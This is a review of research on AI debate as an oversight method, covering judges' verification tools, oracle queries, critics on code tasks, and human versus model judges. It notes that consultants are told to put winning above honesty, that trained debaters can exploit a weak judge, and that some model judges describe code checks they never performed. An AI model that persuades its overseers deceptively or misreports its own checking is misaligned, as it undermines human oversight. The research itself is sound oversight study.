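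## Does a model judge benefit from checking claims itself?

A model judge does not reliably benefit from checking claims itself. In one recent experiment, a judge that could put one or two factual questions to a neutral source made more mistakes than one that could not ask any. When the judge can see the whole problem and must check an answer by its own reasoning, a critic helps only some models.

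In the debates about hidden stories, the quote tool does the checking and the judge only reads the marks. A judge that does its own checking must pick a claim, ask about it in a way that produces a useful reply, and work out what the reply means for the verdict.

| Kind of check | Who chooses what to check | Where the reply comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Marked quotes | The debaters, by quoting | A program that compares strings |
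| Questions to the debaters | The judge | A debater with instructions to win |
| Questions to an oracle | The judge | A model that can read the hidden text |
| Checking a visible answer | The judge | The judge's own reasoning |

### What judges could do with the quote tool

Kenton and colleagues write that both debaters and judges have access to their quote tool, but their appendix on the tool describes only the automatic marking of debaters' quotations. The judge's instructions explain the marks and then ask for a verdict or, in consultancy, a question to the consultant. They give the judge no way to submit a passage to check whether it is genuine. Kenton and colleagues list tool use by judges as an idea for future work.

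One of their sample debates shows what a judge could have done with real access. The question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debater arguing that they are the same quoted a passage saying that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. It had replaced some words in the middle with an ellipsis, so the program marked the whole quotation as unverified. The opposing debater's fuller quotation of the passage includes everything after the ellipsis, without a break.

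A judge with access to the tool could have submitted just those words and, if the opponent had copied them accurately, confirmed that they were genuine. It would still have had to infer that they support the other answer, because two ducts that join to form a third duct are distinct from it.

### Questions to the debaters

The simplest way for a judge to check a claim is to ask the debaters about it. Khan and colleagues ran interactive debates in which the judge could write to both debaters after each round. These questions did not change human judges' accuracy, but they lowered the accuracy of every model judge.

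Khan and colleagues found the human result surprising, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever it is least sure about. The human and model results also come from different tests. People answered 47 questions and wrote their own messages, while the models answered 400 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the messages. The weaker judges only read the resulting transcripts, so their lower accuracy can't come from their own questions, though bad questions from GPT-4-Turbo may have contributed.

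One likely reason questions don't help is that the reply comes from the side the judge is trying to check. Kenton and colleagues' prompt tells consultants to heed the judge's questions but to remember that winning is "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". In later rounds, it tells them to answer in whatever way most supports their argument. A reply may contain a new verified quote, but the consultant chooses which one.

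In a debate, the opponent already has a reason to attack weak claims, so the judge's question may add little. It may even do harm if a debater uses its limited words to answer the judge instead of exposing a false claim.

Two later studies left judges' questions out of their debates, so they add little evidence. Kenton and colleagues did so because of Khan and colleagues' results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did so after finding no significant effect on accuracy from the questions in preliminary runs with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B.

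### An oracle that answers yes or no

A judge might do better with replies from a neutral source. A researcher tested this in 2026 and described the results in a forum post. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, and the researcher generated 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The debaters could read the description of the world.

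The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Neither could read the description, and there was no quote tool. Instead, the judge could send a fixed number of queries to an *oracle*, another copy of the 70B model, which could read the description. The oracle was told to reply "yes" if the description supported an assertion, "no" if the description contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise.

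The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (of 39 debates) | Not tested |

Both judges made more mistakes with one, two or five queries than with none. The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes.

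The first was a misleading reply about a true claim. In one debate, the judge asked the oracle whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the Directorate paid and mentioned no dispute, so the oracle should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", which made the honest debater look wrong.

The wording of the judge's query contributed to this. The query combined two claims, that the Directorate paid and that nobody disputed the penalty, and the text settled only the first. It also asked whether the text *stated* them. "No" is a correct answer to that question in ordinary English, but under the oracle's instructions "no" meant that the text contradicted the claim. The researcher's prescribed wording, which asked whether the text supported an assertion, is ambiguous in the same way. Separate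 queries, "Did the Directorate pay?" and "Did it dispute the penalty?", would probably have produced "yes" and "not addressed".

The second cause was a correct reply about an irrelevant claim. The post's sample debate shows how this could happen. The debaters dispute whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Compact relative to its rival, the Confederacy. The blockade strengthened the Compact's relative economic position, because the Compact learned to smelt iron and the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue when trade moved to the sea. The dishonest debater argues that the Confederacy kept control of the passes.

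Suppose the judge uses its only query to check the claim about the passes, and the oracle confirms it. Only the dishonest side now has a confirmed fact, but control of the passes matters less when trade goes elsewhere. A query about toll revenue would have been far more useful. Verified quotes can also be genuine but irrelevant. However, the quote tool checks both sides' quotations, while a judge with one query learns about only one claim from one side.

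Misleading replies caused about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes, and irrelevant claims caused about 80% of the 8B judge's. The researcher expects irrelevant claims to become less of a problem as judges become more capable, because these mistakes come from choosing a poor query and then reasoning badly about the reply.

A judge can also use a fallible oracle well if it gives each reply the right weight. Take some invented numbers. The judge is 95% sure that a claim is true, and the oracle replies "no" to 80% of false claims and 15% of true ones. After a "no", the odds that the claim is true are

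$$
\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.15}{0.80} \approx 3.6
$$

which is a probability of about 78%. The judge should still believe the claim. If it treats the oracle as infallible, it will reject it. A judge that is usually right without help has the most to lose from this mistake, which may be why the better judge's error rate rose so steeply.

### Which of the increases are more than chance?

The first column of the table below shows how much the dishonest side's win rate rose compared with no queries. The standard errors treat all 318 debates as independent.

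| Judge and queries | Rise in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, 1 query | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 70B, 2 queries | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 70B, 5 queries | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 8B, 1 query | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 8B, 2 queries | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 8B, 5 queries | 4.4 | 3.2 |

On these figures, all three increases for the 70B judge and one of the three for the 8B judge are more than twice their standard error. But the debates come in groups of three on the same question, and some questions are probably harder than others. In the extreme case, where all three debates on a question always end the same way, there are only 106 independent results and the standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.7. Only the 70B judge's increases with one and two queries would then remain clear. However, the judges read the same transcripts in every condition, which makes the comparisons more precise.

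There is fairly strong evidence that one or two queries hurt the 70B judge, but the evidence for the 8B judge is weak. The perfect score with 20 queries shows little, because if the dishonest side's true win rate were still 1.9%, it would win none of 39 debates almost half the time.

The design also made it easier to detect harm from queries than benefit. Without queries, the 70B judge was wrong in only six of 318 debates, so there were six verdicts that queries could correct and 312 that they could make wrong. The 8B judge made about 59 mistakes without queries, and it didn't improve with them either.

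A success rate of 98% without the text or any verified quotes is surprisingly high, given that GPT-4-Turbo scored about 76% on the story debates with marked quotes. These debates may have been easy. In the sample question, only the right answer includes specific figures. The dishonest debater also plays down the honest side's main facts but never denies them. The researcher reports no naive baseline, so it is unclear how often a judge could have picked the right answer without reading a debate.

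Long inputs may have caused some of the 8B judge's trouble, since it reached its input limit whenever it tried to ask many questions. Giving it the same number of uninformative replies would show how much of the effect comes from length alone. The researcher had no budget left for further tests, including one with a better oracle.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues studied a judge that needs no oracle because nothing is hidden from it. A *proposer* writes a solution to a problem and argues for it, a *critic* agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither side has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. They compared this with a form of open consultancy, in which the judge reads the same solution and the proposer's arguments without a critic.

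The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a solver can infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid of coloured cells. In each of the five pairs of models, the judge was worse than the debater at solving the problems. The gap was largest between two Google models, the debater Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and the judge Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%. Judges could not run programs, so they had to trace the code step by step.

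The main measure was *macro-F1*, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For the group of correct solutions, F1 is

$$
F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}
$$

where *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, *FP* the number of wrong ones it approves, and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. The same formula, with the roles reversed, gives an F1 for wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

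The table shows the change in macro-F1, in hundredths, when the judge reads a debate instead of a consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge had done some checking itself when its verdict was correct. Each range covers two versions, one with the later speeches and one without.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate (95% interval) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
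|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

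Debate helped in three of the five pairs, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. With the two larger Qwen models, for example, wrongly approved solutions fell from 16% to 9% of all verdicts. In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference, and the judges checked claims themselves much less when there was a critic. The judge gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, checked claims in most of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in fewer than a third with one.

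### A claim to verify or testimony to summarise

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by how judges treat the critic's objection. A judge can treat it as a *claim to verify* and test it against the problem, or as *testimony to summarise*, reporting what each side said and choosing between them.

Two transcripts show the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*, or answer "No" if that is impossible. The proposer's program used *n* as the lower limit for the total, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the three examples from the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program. With a critic, the judge read the objection that the limit was too low, derived the correct limit itself, and tried a case that neither side had tested. It found that for three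 nodes and a total of 3, the program builds a tree with a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 instead of answering "No", and it rejected the program.

In the second transcript, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1. The proposer's program sets a variable to 1, doubles it for as long as it is smaller than the input, and prints four times the result. For an input of 0, it never doubles the variable, so it prints 4. The critic pointed out that the program fails on 0, though the critic wrongly claimed that the output would be 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table in which the program has a special rule for 0 and prints 1, but the program has no such rule. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

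Elasky and colleagues present the second case as typical of judges that summarise. It looks closer to an invented check, since the judge considered an input of 0 and described code that wasn't there. Tracing three lines of code would have exposed both the judge's mistake and the critic's.

### Does the checking itself make the difference?

In addition to the judge's checking, Elasky and colleagues' hypothesis requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped and failed in the other two, so these five pairs can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

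A comparison with a much simpler judge also raises doubts about the role of checking. Their error rates make it possible to work out how accurate a judge would have been if it had always copied the critic:

| Debater and judge | Judge's accuracy, no critic | Judge's accuracy, with critic | Accuracy from copying the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 81% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 92% | 91% |
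| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 81% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 76% | 78% | 76% |

In the first three pairs, copying the critic would have produced most or all of the gain. The judges may have genuinely checked the claims, but on balance their checks corrected few of the critic's mistakes. This matters for oversight because a judge that merely agrees with a good critic would also agree with a deceptive one. A better test would measure how often the judge overrules a critic that is wrong.

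The gpt-oss judge is puzzling for the opposite reason, because it checked far less after a critic had spoken but its accuracy hardly changed. It was also slightly more accurate than its critic. Reading two opposing opinions seems to have replaced the judge's own checking.

The checking rates are also rough. Another model, Claude Opus, read the verdicts and decided which ones contained a real check, and no person reviewed its decisions. Each rate in the two pairs that didn't benefit is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, with a margin of 10 to 13 percentage points. The fall for gpt-oss-20B is much larger than that margin, but the fall for Qwen3-4B in full debates, from 61–67% to 53%, is not much larger.

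### Telling a judge to check can backfire

In the programming experiments, the judge already had instructions to trace an example itself, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, and to name a specific failing input before rejecting a solution. Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and ran the judges again on the same transcripts.

For Qwen3.5-35B, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate. Debate's advantage for this pair therefore fell from 14 points to about 7, and Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more reliable. The instruction to find a failing input seems to have encouraged the judge to invent one. In one debate, both sides rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it for overwriting the last item of a list, even though the line just above the one it cited prevents this.

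Removing the instructions made little difference to the larger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, but lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 in debate from 0.79 to 0.73. This was partly because gpt-oss-20B more often gave its verdict in a format the program could not read.

The critic also helps a more capable judge less. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same programs, it scored 0.81 in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell to 3 points. With the shorter instructions, the advantage fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The critic's first message provided most of the benefit. In the three pairs where debate helped, adding the later speeches changed 1% to 6% of verdicts and did not raise macro-F1.

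Letting judges run programs would prevent invented traces, but a program's tests can be wrong too. An automated review by Elasky and colleagues found at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used benchmark. One task is to produce a series of dates from a start date to an end date, including both. For 1 to 10 January, the correct output has ten dates, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. A judge that had run this test and trusted it would have rejected a correct program, much as the 70B judge rejected true claims because the oracle had returned "no".

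### People and models with the same tool

None of these experiments gave people and models the same checking tool on the same debates. Khan and colleagues came closest by letting both people and GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters, but the people and the model judged different sets of questions. Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and the researcher who built the oracle used only model judges. In early experiments, Parrish and colleagues let people search the story for 90 seconds, but no model judge had the same chance.

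The quote tool would suit a direct comparison of human and model judges, because its replies are never wrong about what they cover. Both could read the same finished debates and then submit the same number of phrases for the tool to look up in the story. A record of these phrases would show whether a judge went wrong by looking up the wrong thing or by misunderstanding the result.

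## How do people and newer models compare when no evidence is verified?

Without verified evidence, newer models usually end up at least as accurate as people, mainly because they know more before the debate begins, though people tend to gain more from reading the debate. When Khan and colleagues gave people and GPT-4-Turbo verified quotes from a hidden story, people ended up 12 points more accurate. Two later studies tested people and models on factual claims without a quote tool, and people had no such lead in either.

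### Debates about little-known technologies

In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues. For the study, they wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. In each pair, one statement is true and the other is false but plausible, and each fits a broader belief about the topic. For example, one true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false alternative, that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea, fits the false belief that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

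Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. They wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with up to 100 words a turn, and each had to argue from the broader belief behind its statement. In a sample debate, one side points out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other denies that such aircraft worked reliably and argues that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. Nothing was hidden from the judge, but there was no quote tool, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had only the debaters' assertions to go on.

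The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and kept 507 responses. Each person chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and then chose again.

| Protocol | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People started near chance by design. The researchers picked unfamiliar topics and, where necessary, discarded responses at random so that about half of the participants held the true broader belief.

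After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong statement switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right statement switched away from it. Consultancy changed more minds, but 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. It also raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57% to 73%, although they were no more accurate.

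The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 57.6% accuracy among 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. Another 232 people read debates in the same way before joining a group discussion. When their answers from before the discussion are included, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The gain is smaller, 10 points instead of 16, but more reliable, and the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

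Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time. They may have learned the broader fact, but with so few people the result could also be luck.

### Did the models fail to correct themselves?

Each model judged about 100 claims, with the debaters' arguments in both orders. The table gives the results when the models had no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns follow from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

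| Judge | Right before | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all 324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
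| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

These figures don't support the paper's title very well. GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044), Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant (p = 0.068), and the average change across the five models was almost zero. Three of the five corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and all five abandoned right answers less often. The correction rates are rough because the models had so few wrong answers to correct.

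The models' high starting accuracy explains much of the difference. If a judge starts with accuracy *s*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *a* of its right ones, its final accuracy is

$$
s(1 - a) + (1 - s)c
$$

With people's rates, *c* = 0.35 and *a* = 0.16, a judge that started at 85% accuracy would fall to about 77%, slightly below Claude Sonnet 4. At these rates, debate raises accuracy only for judges that start below about 69%. This calculation is a little unfair to people, because someone who knew the answer would presumably be harder to talk out of it than someone who had guessed. But it shows that a judge can lose accuracy in a debate without being easier to mislead than people are.

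The title fits the three small open-weight models better. After debate, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Google's Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's decline was statistically significant.

Positional bias accounts for much of this. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 42.4% when it came second. If the researchers had always put the true side first, debate would have seemed to help Llama. Gemma scored 67.7% and 27.3%, below its unaided 72.3% in both orders. Order did not significantly affect Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers tested it with implanted beliefs.

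### Implanted beliefs

Carro and colleagues also ran the models with standing instructions to hold either the true or the false broader belief, so that the models would start near chance, as people had. The researchers told each model to answer authentically from that perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate. The row for people covers the 92 participants in the main debate experiment, grouped by the beliefs they actually held.

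| Judge | True belief | False belief | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% | 41% → 58% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 50% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% | 53% → 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 52% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 52% → 51% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly overall. GPT-5.2's result is strange because it corrected 43% of its mistakes without instructions but moved further from the truth with a false belief.

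A likely explanation is that the model was playing a role and the debate showed it how to play the role better. Before the debate, a judge told that supersonic aircraft don't exist has to work out which statement about 1970s policy fits that belief. The debate makes this obvious, because each debater argues from one of the two broader beliefs. A model trying to stay in character would then choose the matching statement more often, whether or not it was true. GPT-5.2 chose the matching statement more often after the debate, whichever belief it was given.

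The models also followed their implanted beliefs more closely than people followed their real ones. Before any debate, models chose the statement that matched their belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have interpreted the instructions as contradictory, in which case the results partly reflect how each model resolves conflicting instructions. The runs without implanted beliefs are therefore better evidence about model judges.

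The researchers tried other ways of implanting beliefs in the small open-weight models. One was to constrain a model's internal activity to stay closer to a persona, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any of these models under any method.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted the answers of 216 human participants into 72 groups of three, whose members had read debates on the same question but never met. The majority was right in 43% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy was 46% before the debate and 65% after it.

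Most of this gain comes from the debate, since both figures compare votes before and after it. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is very close to what the researchers found. Majority voting therefore seems to have added about four points, and weighting by confidence corrected only two more groups.

In another experiment, 127 people read debates and then discussed them in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved by three points, which was not significant.

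The main model panels consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with implanted beliefs, either two true and one false or the reverse. Confidence-weighted voting raised their accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%, which is not a significant change. But the distribution of beliefs had almost determined the result in advance, because voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three judges had been instructed to make. After the debate, panels with a true majority were right 95% of the time and panels with a false majority 15%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether several models judging normally would outperform one.

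Making the three copies discuss the debate until they agreed lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion clearly helped only the panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. These judges also had different demographic personas, so the researchers cannot tell whether the mix of models or personas helped. They did not test voting with these mixed panels, although voting had been the best method for people.

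### Controversial claims with citations

The earlier study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims on which people already had strong opinions. It selected 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. The 68 human judges came from a pool of 650 survey respondents, half of them with mainstream views and half sceptical of vaccines and masks.

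| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a participant's persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a participant's persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Debate raised people's accuracy by seven points, from a starting 63.2%. Consultancy lowered accuracy slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The sceptical judges improved with both protocols, while the mainstream judges improved with debate but fell from 63% to 56% with consultancy. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept that answer only 40% of the time.

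Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy in final accuracy may partly be due to how Rahman and colleagues chose the judges. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more carefully selected and more practised, although they started with about the same accuracy.

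People and the plain GPT-4o judge had almost the same accuracy, but they often disagreed about the same debate. Their verdicts matched 68% of the time. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on

$$
0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%
$$

of the debates, so people and GPT-4o shared only some of their mistakes. A developer who replaced people with GPT-4o would get the same average accuracy but a different verdict on about a third of the debates.

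The debaters could cite evidence, but nobody checked it. For each claim, the researchers collected web sources that included both reliable pages and misinformation. GPT-4o then expanded the short search excerpts into longer passages for the debaters to use. The judges saw the highlighted evidence and web addresses but could not read the sources, and no program checked the evidence against them. In the persona judges' instructions, "verified" meant only that a highlighted phrase came with a web address. In the version with known personas, debaters were instructed to write their points in their own words, so many honest citations would have failed a word-for-word check.

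Rahman and colleagues credit the personas for the best scores, but the judges with personas also received different instructions about evidence. They had to challenge claims without a proper citation and compare the credibility of each side's verified evidence. The plain judges' instructions mentioned sources in more general terms. Khan and colleagues had found that a few sentences about evidence can change how a judge treats quotations, so the wording may explain part of the eight-point difference. Giving the plain judge the same evidence instructions would separate the effect of the personas from the effect of the wording.

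### Why might models judge debates poorly?

One possible reason is that models have little practice at judging debates, as Kenton and colleagues suggested about their own judges. Users mostly ask models questions directly, so the training data probably contains many such exchanges. Developers also choose between training methods partly by their scores on benchmarks, which usually consist of direct questions. If this is right, a model could answer a question correctly when asked directly but get it wrong after reading arguments about it.

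Claude Sonnet 4 fits this description. Without implanted beliefs, its accuracy dropped from 84% to 77% after a consultancy and from 85% to 79% after a debate, so reading arguments seems to have hurt it whether or not there was an opponent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash don't fit as well, since both corrected some of their mistakes and abandoned almost no right answers. Their training may have included more practice at comparing arguments, but we can't tell from these results. Kenton and colleagues propose training judges on debates to test the idea. The earlier success with GPT-3.5-Turbo offers some support, though a fair test would also give another copy the same amount of training on ordinary questions.

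Another explanation, from Carro and colleagues, is that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks. The models had probably learned the relevant facts already. For a model that has learned about Concorde, a debate mainly adds a skilled case for the wrong answer. This would explain why debate helped these models so little when debates about hidden stories had helped earlier model judges so much, even if models are no worse than people at judging.

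Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not too much more. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, while the small open-weight models were too weak to follow the arguments. GPT-5.2 fits this explanation poorly, because it is newer and generally more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 and so should have benefited even less. They call the idea tentative because they did not deliberately vary the capability gap.

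### What verified quotes could change

Verified quotes would probably help people more than models in the debates about technology. A quotation about Concorde's first commercial flight, marked as verified, would give many people new information and make the opponent's denial hard to believe. GPT-5.2 would gain less because it almost certainly knows about the flight already. Newer models would lose this advantage in debates about an obscure story, and neither study can show whether people would then outperform them again.

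The gap between the 59% that people scored here and the 88% that people scored with verified quotes doesn't measure the effect of the quotes, because the experiments also used different questions, debaters and judges. The judges in the story experiments were trained and selected, while these participants each judged a single debate. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them. As a result, the debater with the right answer sometimes had to defend a broad claim that a well-informed judge might reasonably doubt. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which depends on what counts as an organ.

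The two studies show that people can benefit from debate without verified evidence. They cannot show whether newer models distinguish verified quotes from unverified ones, because neither study gave its judges a reliable mark of which quotes were verified. Researchers could test this by repeating the debates with a hidden source and a quote tool, and adding a version in which the tool marks nothing. Carro and colleagues drew their true statements from reliable sources such as NASA, which could serve as the hidden text. But a page chosen to support the true statement would leave the other debater with little to quote, so the judge could often be right just by picking the side with more quotations.

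Rahman and colleagues' collection of web pages would give both sides something to quote. The tool would mark misinformation as verified whenever a debater copied it accurately, and the judge would have to decide which sources to trust. The story experiments did not test this, because both debaters quoted from the same text and the story determined the right answer.

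## What happens when debaters are optimised to win over a weak judge?

Optimising debaters to win has mostly helped so far. It made judges more accurate in debates about hidden stories and made the trained model better at solving mathematics problems. But the gains from training were small, and some debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Developers would use debate mainly to train models, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Training would push debaters towards whatever the judge favours, whether that is quoting more relevant evidence, writing at greater length or sounding confident. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward.

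### Measuring persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues call one debater more persuasive than another if it wins more than half of their debates. Some answers are easier to defend, so each debater argues both sides of every question. Measuring persuasiveness this way requires only the judge's verdicts, so it would also work where nobody knows the right answers.

To compare many debaters, the researchers converted win rates into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

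$$
\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}
$$

With equal ratings, each debater wins half the time. A debater with a 100-point lead wins

$$
\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-100/400}} \approx 64\%
$$

of the time. Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set Claude 2.1, without any selection among drafts, at zero.

Each debater also has one rating for defending right answers, $E^C$, and another for defending wrong ones, $E^I$. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy depends on the difference between them:

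$$
\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}
$$

If debaters' rating for defending right answers is 200 points higher than their rating for defending wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is 76%, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo's in the main experiment. If optimisation raised both ratings by 100 points, accuracy would stay the same. It rises only if debaters improve more at defending right answers than at defending wrong ones.

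### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

In Khan and colleagues' tournament of 20 debaters, which used verified quotes, debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were higher-rated. The pattern also held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

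The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating. A more capable model probably also understands the story better, so the trend doesn't come from optimisation alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds that it is unclear whether judge accuracy still rises with skill among debaters at the level of GPT-4.

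As consultants became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer improved more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for right answers and so have more room to improve at defending wrong ones. That should also apply to debaters, but the judge became more accurate as they became more persuasive, so having an opponent seems to change which arguments succeed.

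Some of the contrast is arithmetic. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge in a share *r* of cases when it is right and *w* when it is wrong. Then

$$
\text{win rate} = \frac{r + w}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{r + (1 - w)}{2}
$$

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, accuracy can be at most 150% minus the win rate. Arnesen and colleagues report that the judge agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its accuracy with them must have been below 60%. Debate has no such limit, because one debater wins whenever the other loses.

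### Persuading one judge or any judge

In these experiments, a copy of the main judge usually selected the drafts. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Base select them instead, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. Some of the benefit may therefore depend on matching the arguments to one judge's preferences.

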